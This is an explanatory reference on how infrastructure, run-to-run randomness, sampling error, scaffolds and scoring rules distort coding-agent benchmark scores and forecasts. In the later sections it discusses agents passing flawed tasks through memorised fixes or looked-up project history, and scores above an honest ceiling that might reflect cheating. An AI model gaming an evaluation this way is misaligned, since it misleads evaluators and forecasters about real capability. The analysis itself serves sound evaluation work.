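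An agent runs programs while it works, so the computer it runs on affects the patch as well as the grading. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing system.

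The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down the container if the agent exceeded it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. System errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, but the change in score was small enough to be chance. Most of the agents that had been running out of memory were not heading toward a correct solution. With no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory helped the agent solve tasks, for example by letting it install large software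 packages or run heavy tests. The total rise in score from strict enforcement to no limit was 6 points.

In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large Python packages for data analysis, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard tools and are unaffected. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. Tight and loose limits are both reasonable to test, but they measure slightly different skills.

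The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. It replicated the main result on several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other models. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Rerunning the benchmark under the same memory limit would not expose this kind of error, because the limit shifts every run's score in the same direction.

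Time limits and the connection to the model can also affect scores. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it did not measure this formally. Outside testers often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* treats this as a source of error separate from the benchmark's set-up. The Decoder lists problems with this access, including cut-off answers, request limits and settings that the host passes on incorrectly. It adds that hosts tend to serve new models worse than established ones, so a score from the week of a release may be too low.

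Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. The maintainers also corrected 19 tasks, partly because results varied between runs. They require new runs after any change to a task's resources, because the change can affect what an agent does. If they correct only a test, they regrade the existing runs.

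### How much does an agent's score vary between runs?

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. Agents build on their own earlier steps, so one different word can lead to a different patch.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They tested three open models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, the model's usual setting and 0. Each of these 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, 60,000 attempts in all. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Mistral's Devstral 2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% in one scaffold, with single runs between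 61.8% and 65.0%.

Temperature 0 did not make the runs identical. The computers that run a model do many calculations in parallel, and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most likely. In one Django task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. The plan in one run was then to search for a particular class, and in the other it was to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

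Much of this variation cancels out in the average. Devstral 2 solved about 49% of the tasks in all five attempts and 76% in at least one, so its results varied on roughly a quarter of the benchmark. Yet the standard deviation of its overall score was only 1.1 points. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports the same pattern for GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in each of six runs, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. In *AgentLens* (2026), a different test of coding agents, one model passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The standard deviation of its overall score was 0.94 points on a 100-point scale.

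Averaging repeated runs reduces this error. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Nine runs need not be expensive. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, nine runs of all 500 tasks would cost about $5,800.

These numbers come from models that solved at most about 64% of the tasks. Stronger models should vary less because they have fewer borderline tasks left. If chance affects each task separately, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the average score. At an average score of 97%, this limit is about 0.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations for a standard deviation of 0.7 points would then roughly apply, and two runs would be enough to detect a 2-point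 gain.

### Which gaps on a leaderboard are too small to trust?

Even if every run gave the same result, 500 tasks would still be only a sample of the problems that a benchmark stands for. A different 500 of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, and for a score of 80% on 500 tasks it is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

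A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this uncertainty into variation between runs and variation from the choice of tasks. For a single run, the standard error formula already includes both, so adding the run-to-run variation again would count it twice. Devstral 2's score of 63.5% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the variation between its runs is 1.1 points, averaging very many runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.9 points. The remaining error comes from the choice of tasks, and only using more tasks can reduce it.

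Comparing two models is more precise when both attempt the same tasks, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. Wang compared many pairs of models task by task, including on Verified, and found that when two models have similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score. If the models had attempted different tasks, it would be about 1.4 times as large. The table shows how large the gap between two such models must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

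| Score on 500 tasks | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 80% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 97% | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

Many gaps on the Vals AI leaderboard are smaller than this. Eighteen of its 88 entries scored between 76.2% and 79.6%, and no two are far enough apart to rank with confidence. Claude Opus 5 led the next model by 0.6 points, or three tasks. Its 2-point lead over the seventh-place model would be just large enough if those were the only two models compared, but picking the widest gap among seven models makes a chance result more likely. Claude Opus 4.6 was one task ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Anthropic's comparison and three tasks behind it in the Vals AI results, and both gaps are too small to show which model is better.

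The same test applies to successive models from one developer. On the Vals AI leaderboard, with the same scaffold, Anthropic's Opus models rose from 76.4% for version 4.5 to 78.2%, 82.0%, 88.6% and then 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. The first increase is too small to distinguish from chance, and the second barely passes the test. The last two increases and the overall rise of about 20 points are clear. A forecaster can be confident that scores rose, but not that progress was slower between the first two releases than between the next two.

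Scores on small groups of tasks are much less certain. Vals AI counts 42 tasks in Verified that should take a person between one and four hours. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 7.7 points, which matters to anyone using long tasks to estimate a time horizon. Removing unreliable tasks takes out one source of error but increases sampling error, because fewer tasks remain. On GSO, a score of 40% has a standard error of 4.9 points with all 102 tasks, and 7.8 points with only the 39 that passed every replay.

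All these standard errors assume that the tasks are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that a correct standard error can be more than three times the one testers usually report. Suppose a tester runs 500 tasks ten times each and treats the outcomes as 5,000 independent results. For a score of 80%, the calculated standard error falls from 1.8 points to 0.6. But if every task gave the same result each time, the repeats added no information and the correct standard error is still 1.8 points.

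Tasks from the same project can cause a similar problem. A model that is unusually good at Django tasks has an advantage on nearly half of Verified. The benchmark therefore measures general software skill less precisely than 500 tasks from 500 projects would, and the true uncertainty of an 80% score is probably more than 1.8 points.

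## How much do the agent set-up and the scoring rule change the ranking?

Changing either the agent set-up (the scaffold and the limits on time, steps and tokens) or the scoring rule can change which model ranks first. The tester chooses both beforehand. More runs and more tasks reduce chance error, but they don't remove the effect of these choices.

### The same model in different scaffolds

In June 2025, Brand and Denain concluded that performance on Verified depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through fixed steps instead of letting it choose its own. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often called the tools incorrectly, and each time they did, they failed the task. Other scaffolds raise scores by having the model write several patches and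 then picking one, but this costs more.

The first three rows below come from Brand and Denain, the next three from CAIS, and the last two from Dan and colleagues. Terminus-2 gives the model a terminal and no other tools. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Codex is OpenAI's own agent.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
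| GPT-4o | Verified | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pro | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex) | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | 14.7 |
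| Kimi K3 | Pro, repaired | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | 1.7 |
| Inkling | Pro, repaired | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | 7.5 |

Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that coding benchmarks are a poor fit for agents' real work, cites practitioners who saw Claude Opus 4.5's score vary by 4 to 10 points.

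The gaps at the bottom of the table may be small because a model that solves over 95% of a benchmark in one scaffold has little room to improve in another. Scaffolds may still matter on harder tasks. Of the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classed as hard, Inkling solved 21 (41%) with Pi and 32 (63%) with OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also calculated that the task explained 32% of the variation in single results (solved or failed), the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Single results vary so much that even a real difference in average scores explains little of the total variation. Across the three models, the average score was 95.2% with OpenCode, 94.3% with mini-swe-agent and 92.2% with Pi. A 3-point difference would be enough to change many places on a leaderboard.

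### Does the scaffold change the order of the models?

A better scaffold can change the ranking only if it helps some models more than others, and CAIS's results on Pro show that it does. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 comes first with 57.7%, and the two Claude models score 53.4% and 51.6%. Without a task-by-task comparison, two scores near 50% on 731 tasks must differ by about 5.1 points to be statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6's lead of 6.2 points over GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 is significant, but GPT-5.4's lead of 4.3 points in the developers' reports is not, so chance may account for part of the reversal. The scaffold was also not the only difference between the set-ups, because CAIS blocked GitHub and hid the project history, and the developers may have used other settings.

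Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for the same effect in the public task-by-task results of 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard. They tried to work out which model and scaffold each entry had used, but only 61 entries listed a single model in a usable form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with a range of 8.8 points across the top 30 entries on the leaderboard.

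The ranking of the scaffolds also depended on the model. An agent from the company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM's agent and Agentless switched order when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues tested nine such combinations and found that six differed by more than chance would explain. A forecaster therefore can't correct old scores by subtracting a fixed number of points for each scaffold.

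These ranges probably overstate the scaffold's own effect. The entries came from different teams at different dates, and a team that builds a better scaffold may also spend more on each attempt. Even entries with the same scaffold name and model differed by a median of 5.4 points. Three EPAM entries using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so the scaffold name evidently covered several versions of the software.

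Controlled experiments find smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks, with the same time limit and nearly the same instructions. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% to 50% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% to 46%. With only 50 tasks, chance could account for most of these differences. Token use varied far more. The OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although part of that ratio may reflect how each scaffold counts tokens.

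A tester can respond by running every model in one standard scaffold. CAIS does this on Pro, and the SWE-bench team did it for a new set of results in February 2026. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) welcomed those results because they did not come from the models' developers. A standard scaffold can still favour one developer's models. OpenAI's models did worse in Terminus-2 than in Codex, by up to 25 points for GPT-5, while the two Claude models matched or exceeded Anthropic's own figures.

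Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial agents to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that tuning the scaffold to each model makes comparison difficult and risks fitting the scaffold to the benchmark. Trends measured with a standard scaffold show how models improve under fixed conditions, while trends measured with commercial agents also include improvements in the software that developers build around the models. Someone forecasting what companies will be able to automate probably needs the commercial-agent trend.

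### Steps, minutes and tokens

A score also depends on how many steps the agent may take. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model trained for SWE-agent on writing single functions for Django. The model scored 39.6 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. It scored 66.6 without any scaffold, so the scaffold had made the task harder and the extra steps mostly made up for that. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, leaves out performance comparisons because benchmark scores mix the effects of the scaffold's design with those of the model, the prompts, the step limits and the cost caps.

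Time limits can also affect the ranking. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 tasks and still passed 65 of them. If it had passed the other 13 with more time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra, which ranked three places higher.

Developers also sell models with several effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which measures how code quality declines in projects built with AI, lists each setting as a separate entry. GPT-6 Astra solved 31.6% of the steps at the "XHigh" setting, at a cost of $3.87 per step, and 29.1% at "Medium", at $1.33 per step. The two entries also used different versions of Codex, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole 2.5-point difference. Dan and colleagues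 avoid some of this confusion by reporting every result for a "system", which they define as a combination of model, scaffold and effort setting.

Token limits affect long attempts more than their size suggests, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, and after n steps it has read

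2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

A limit of 2 million tokens would stop such an agent after 44 steps. A limit ten times as high would allow about 140 steps, only three times as many. A tight limit may therefore cut off hard tasks while leaving easy ones unaffected.

### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits for Verified at the same time, and reran its most important models. It reports that their performance improved "significantly". The new scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the result and the number of tokens it has left. It includes a tool for running commands and two editing tools, one in the style used by Anthropic's models and one in the style used by OpenAI's models. An agent may use up to 2 million new tokens and 20 million tokens of repeated conversation per task.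 Epoch AI says models rarely reach those limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

Epoch AI's record of the change lists no scores from before and after, so how much each model improved is unknown. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the announcement, gives post-upgrade scores of 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2, and compares the GPT-5.1 score with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. If these figures are right, GPT-5.1 still scored about 8 points lower with Epoch AI's upgraded set-up than with OpenAI's. That gap doesn't measure how much the upgrade added, because it compares Epoch AI's new set-up with OpenAI's rather than with its own old one.

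The upgrade created a break in Epoch AI's series. Suppose an older model scored 60% in the old set-up and would score 67% in the new one, where a newer model scores 72%. The newer model is 5 points better, but a chart that joined the two published scores would show a gain of 12 points. Epoch AI prevents this by showing only results from the new version on its default graph.

To use the older results as well, forecasters need models that ran in both versions, so they can estimate how far the scores shifted. Applying the average shift to every model would be a poor correction, because a change in set-up can affect models differently. On Pro, changing from Terminus-2 to Codex added 4 points for GPT-5.4 and almost 15 for GPT-5.4 nano, and the three changes that Epoch AI made at once probably also helped some models more than others. Rerunning every old model would be better, but developers eventually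 withdraw them.

The break can also affect the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI lists the old and new versions of the mathematics test FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, but it lists SWE-bench Verified only once. If that single entry mixed scores from both versions, the index would count part of the upgrade as progress by the models.

### Two ways to score a faster program

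The scoring rule can change the ranking even when the agent set-up is fixed. On the Snorkel AI leaderboard, the four highest entries each have three solve rates, labelled strict, iso and core. Of the four, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate, GPT-5.6 Sol the best iso rate and Claude Opus 5.5 the best core rate.

The effect is much larger on the benchmarks in which agents make programs faster. Chen and colleagues compared the rules of two of them. GSO counts successes:

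score = 100 × (number of successes) / N

N is the number of tasks. A success is a correct patch whose speedup at least matches the reference patch's. With 102 tasks, each success adds 0.98 points. A correct patch that falls just short of the reference speedup scores zero, as does one that breaks the program.

SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. For each task it calculates the ratio

r = (speedup from the agent's patch) / (speedup from the reference patch)

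and combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

score = N / (sum over all tasks of 1/max(r, 0.001))

Suppose a program takes 12 seconds, the reference patch cuts this to 6 and the agent's patch cuts it to 8. The speedups are 2 and 1.5, so r is 1.5/2, or 0.75. GSO would give this patch no credit. SWE-fficiency would add 1/0.75, or about 1.33, to the sum in the denominator of the score, so a smaller sum means a better score.

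A task adds one unit when the agent matches the reference. Beating the reference lowers that by less than one unit, however fast the patch is, because 1/r can't fall below zero, but falling short can raise it by far more. The 0.001 floor in the formula limits each task to 1,000 units.

SWE-fficiency treats a patch that fails its tests as no change at all, a speedup of 1. The failure then adds as many units as the reference patch's speedup. The median reference patch makes its program about 2.3 times as fast, so failing a typical task adds 2.3 units, while failing a task where the reference patch makes the program 1,000 times as fast adds 1,000.

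Under SWE-fficiency's rule, an agent that matches the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks but fails one of these extreme tasks would have a sum of 497 + 1,000 and a score of 498/1,497, or 0.33. A second agent that reaches only half the reference speedup on every task would add two units per task and score 498/996, or 0.50. GSO's rule would give the first agent 99.8% and the second zero. In SWE-fficiency, the first agent could not overtake the second by improving its other patches, because even infinitely fast programs on those 497 tasks would leave its score below 0.50.

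### Re-scoring the same patches

Eight models have public results on both benchmarks. All were run in the same scaffold, OpenHands, so scaffold differences cannot explain changes in their order. The table gives each model's rank and score under the official rules and under a variant of SWE-fficiency's rule, with a floor of 0.5, that Chen and colleagues tried.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 | SWE-fficiency tasks where it beat the reference |
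|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1st (41.2%) | 3rd (0.155) | 1st (0.952) | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2nd (27.5%) | 4th (0.148) | 2nd (0.944) | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3rd (26.5%) | 1st (0.225) | 3rd (0.904) | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4th (18.6%) | 7th (0.102) | 4th (0.888) | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5th (14.7%) | 5th (0.116) | 7th (0.767) | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6th (9.8%) | 6th (0.106) | 6th (0.818) | 185 |
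| GPT-5 | 7th (6.9%) | 2nd (0.157) | 5th (0.867) | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th (3.9%) | 8th (0.031) | 8th (0.613) | 38 |

Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, 9 are in opposite order in the official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings. Five of those 9 pairs include GPT-5, which ranks 7th on GSO and 2nd on SWE-fficiency.

A few tasks largely determine the SWE-fficiency score. Chen and colleagues calculated that each model's ten worst tasks, which are 2% of the benchmark, contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 added about 746 to the sum, a third of the total. If the model had matched the reference on that task, its score would have been 0.34 instead of 0.225.

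GPT-5's second place is equally fragile. Its sum was about 3,170 units (lower is better), compared with 3,207 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3,360 for GPT-5.2, although each of those models beat the reference on about 30 more tasks than GPT-5 did. GPT-5's lead of about 190 units over GPT-5.2 is less than a fifth of what one task at the floor can add.

The scoring rules explain only part of the disagreement between the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 6, but it rose to 11 when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results. Differences between the tasks must account for some of the remaining reversals, and chance for others, since GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only one task on GSO.

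With a floor of 0.5, a failed task can add at most two units, one more than a match. Chen and colleagues chose this value to make the largest penalty equal the largest possible reward. Six of the eight models changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. The new order is much closer to GSO's, with only 3 pairs reversed, all among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So most of the disagreement between the official rankings disappears when no single task can outweigh hundreds of others.

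### Are heavy penalties justified?

Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to penalise severe slowdowns, and they do not propose 0.5 as the right floor. The harmonic mean also has a practical meaning. If every program took one second with the reference patch, it would take 1/r seconds with the agent's, and the sum in the denominator would be the total running time. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.225 would then mean that the programs took 4.4 times as long in total with its patches as with the reference patches. A company running all of them would notice a job that took 746 seconds instead of one, but a median would not show it.

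A low floor also rewards agents that find the largest gains. GSO's rule treats missing a change that would make a program 1,000 times as fast the same as missing one that would save a tenth of the time, although the first is a more serious failure. A floor of 0.5 has a similar defect, because a patch that achieves 40% of the reference speedup scores no higher than a failed one.

But real programs do not all take the same time or run equally often, so the total running time in this calculation doesn't match any actual user's. The ranking is also imprecise. When ten tasks carry most of the weight, it is at best about as precise as a ranking from a few dozen tasks, however many others the tester runs, and replacing a handful of extreme tasks could reorder the leaderboard. This is a serious weakness for a trend line, because fixing one failure can look like a general advance. The harmonic mean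 suits a buyer who is worried about the worst case, but a forecaster would do better with the median ratio or the share of tasks at reference speed, plus a separate count of severe failures.

### How much room is left on the speed benchmarks?

In the official scores, the best model in the table reached the reference on only 41% of GSO's tasks. But Chen and colleagues found that at least one of ten public submissions had matched or beaten the reference patch on 384 (85%) of the 450 tasks that had passed every replay. All 450 tasks had at least one correct patch, and on 449 of them a correct patch made the program faster than the original.

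The other 66 tasks were mostly near misses. The best available patch reached a median of 85% of the reference speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In 32 of the 66 tasks, the best patch used the same broad kind of optimisation as the reference, such as a better algorithm, but usually did not take it far enough.

The 85% combines the best result on each task, picked after the fact from different submissions, so no single agent achieved it. If ten agents each succeeded on a random half of the tasks, together they would succeed on about 99.9% of them, though each would score only 50%. Real agents' successes overlap more, but the gap on SWE-fficiency is still wide. The submissions together reached the reference on 354 of 411 tasks (86%), while the best single model in the table beat it on 259 of 498 (52%). The gap is approximate because the two percentages cover slightly different tasks and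 standards. Picking the best of ten timings also favours patches that happened to run fast when they were timed.

A company could capture some of this gain by running several agents and keeping the fastest correct patch, but it would have to pay for every attempt and recognise a correct patch without the benchmark's hidden tests. The pooled figure is therefore an optimistic estimate of what today's agents could do together, and it belongs on a separate chart from single-agent scores.

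Pooling adds less on Verified, where the leading agents mostly solve the same tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries together solved 449 of the 500 tasks, compared with 396 for the best single entry. The ten entries had 285 solved tasks in common.

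## What do these errors do to a trend line?

Constant errors change the height and steepness of a trend line, while errors that change over time add a trend of their own. A simple formula, which is this reference's own and does not come from any of the studies, shows by how much:

S = (1 − b)[p + (1 − p)f] + b·m

Here S is the score and b is the share of tasks that are flawed, meaning their tests reject correct work. On the remaining, sound tasks, p is the agent's true success rate and f is the false acceptance rate, the chance that a wrong patch passes. Finally, m is the share of flawed tasks the agent still passes, because it has memorized the original fix or happens to make the choice the tests require.

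For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit puts b at 0.164 or more. We have to calculate f, because studies of false acceptance usually report what share of passing patches are wrong, not what share of wrong patches pass. In the study by Wang and colleagues, about 58% of all attempts passed, and 11% of those passes were wrong, so wrong patches that passed made up about 6.4% of all attempts. If every failed patch was wrong, about 48% of all attempts were wrong, which puts f at roughly 0.13. Nobody has measured m directly, so the example below uses 0.3.

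### Errors that stay the same

With these values fixed, the formula becomes

S = 0.158 + 0.727p

An agent that truly solves 20% of the sound tasks scores 30%, and one that solves 95% scores 85%. Loose tests and lucky passes raise the weak agent's score, while strict tests lower the strong agent's. The two effects cancel when the true success rate is about 58%. Every 10-point gain in true success adds 7.3 points to the score.

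A forecaster who knows the constants can correct for them. To estimate when agents will truly solve 90% of the tasks, the forecaster can find the date when the trend reaches 81%. The errors don't change the ranking, because a higher p always gives a higher S.

Errors in the choice of tasks often shift the whole trend line without changing its slope much. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that tasks taking people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. A sample that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's time horizon. The researchers are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon.

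### Errors that change

If f and m change as well as p, the change in the score is approximately

ΔS ≈ (1 − b)(1 − f)Δp + (1 − b)(1 − p)Δf + b·Δm

where Δ means the change over a period. Only the first term is real progress.

If m rises from 0.3 to 0.6 because newer models have memorized more of the original fixes, the score rises by 4.9 points even though the agents are no better at solving sound tasks. For comparison, the top score on Verified rose by 6 points in the six months to February 2026. Even a rise in m from 0 to 1 would add only 16.4 points, so memorization could distort a trend for a year or two but could not sustain one.

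The false acceptance rate, f, has probably changed too. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on the original SWE-bench in 2023, and OpenAI's reviewers later discarded 68% of the tasks they screened from that set. Even if the tests for all the discarded tasks had rejected every correct patch, Claude 2's score implies that f was at most about 6%, compared with roughly 13% for agents of early 2025. A likely reason for the increase is that better agents more often write patches that are nearly right.

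False acceptance added about 5 points to the score in 2025. This contribution must shrink as agents approach 100%, because few wrong patches remain. At a true success rate of 95%, false acceptance would add only 2.5 points even if half of the wrong patches passed. It may therefore have made the trend too steep at first and may make it too flat later.

The value of b stays fixed unless somebody edits the benchmark. When somebody repairs the tasks, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro, b falls and scores jump at that date. A change of set-up, such as Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade, causes a similar jump by raising p.

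The formula doesn't account for answers that an agent remembers or looks up on a sound task, which count towards p even though the agent did not work them out. In Cursor's test, blocking access to the web and the project history lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro by 14 points, so p can be far too high when that access is open.

### How high can an honest score go?

An agent that solves every sound task but passes none of the flawed ones has p = 1 and m = 0, so its score is 1 − b, the attainable ceiling. For Verified, this ceiling is 83.6%, or 418 of the 500 tasks.

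Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 63% of the flawed ones:

m ≥ (0.939 − 0.836) / 0.164 = 0.63

If it passed only 95% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 88% of the flawed ones.

For Pro, b excludes tasks whose main fault is weak tests, because weak tests still accept correct work. They raise f but don't lower the ceiling. With those tasks excluded, b is 23.3% in OpenAI's agent-assisted review and 24.7% in its engineers' count, which gives ceilings of 76.7% and 75.3%. An industry article by Hyrax (2026) gives a "noise ceiling" of about 70% for Pro. That figure matches OpenAI's overall estimate of 30% broken tasks, which includes those with weak tests, so it is too low as an attainable ceiling.

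The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of b. The forum comment comes from *swe bench pro is even worse*, a discussion of OpenAI's audit. The scores are 93.9% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, the latter by Claude Mythos 5.

| Benchmark | Source of b | b | Attainable ceiling | Least share of flawed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | OpenAI | 16.4% | 83.6% | 63% |
| Verified | Aggarwal and Hu, all flagged tasks | 23.4% | 76.6% | 74% |
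| Verified | Aggarwal and Hu, most severe rating only | 7.8% | 92.2% | 22% |
| Pro | OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 23.3% | 76.7% | 15% |
| Pro | OpenAI, engineers | 24.7% | 75.3% | 20% |
| Pro | forum comment, low estimate | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Pro | forum comment, high estimate | 24% | 76% | 18% |

Scores above the ceiling do not prove that an agent cheated, because a flawed task can still be passable. A test that requires one of two reasonable choices will still accept about half of the honest solutions. If honest solutions passed half of the flawed tasks in Verified, an agent without inside knowledge could score up to 91.8%. The ceiling is therefore useful as a reference point for examining how an agent passed the flawed tasks, but not as a hard limit in a forecast.

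One possible explanation is that Claude Mythos Preview had memorised some of the tasks. Anthropic tested this by removing tasks the model might have memorised. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the SWE-bench results held up at every threshold for removing tasks. This is evidence against memorisation as the main cause, though it comes from the developer. The model may also be good at inferring what a project's maintainers would have written, which is a useful skill but not the one the task describes.

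### How much of a gain comes from flawed tasks?

A score above the ceiling sets a minimum for m, but a score below it barely constrains m. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on Verified, so it passed between 77% of the sound tasks (if it passed every flawed one) and 97% (if it passed no flawed ones). The range for Claude Mythos Preview is narrower, from 93% to 100%.

The 13-point gain between the two models could therefore have very different explanations. If both models passed the same share of the flawed tasks, the gain on sound tasks was about 16 points. But there could also have been no gain on sound tasks, if both models passed 95% of them and the share of flawed tasks passed rose from about 8% to 88%. A rise that large is unlikely, but it is consistent with the overall scores. Results for each task would show where the gain came from.

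Pro has the same problem on a larger scale because more of its tasks are flawed. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, places the model's score on Pro roughly three months ahead of the trend, but notes concerns about memorisation. The top score on Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, or about 7 points a month. A rise in m from 10% to 40% would also add 7 points, which would look like an extra month of progress.

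### One slowdown, two readings

The S-shaped curve that forecasters usually fit to benchmark scores is the logistic curve:

S(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

C is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half of C, and k sets how fast the score rises. To fit the curve, a forecaster can convert each score to log-odds, ln(S/(C − S)), which rise in a straight line if the scores follow the curve. Steady progress then adds the same amount of log-odds every month, even though the gains in points shrink near the ceiling.

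*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) first fits a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings by release date. These ratings measure how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The paper then uses this S-curve to predict a benchmark score from the rating. On past data for 38 models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates.

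Their curve for Verified has a ceiling of 100%. It predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the curve would never have reached 90%, so the same method could not have given a date for it.

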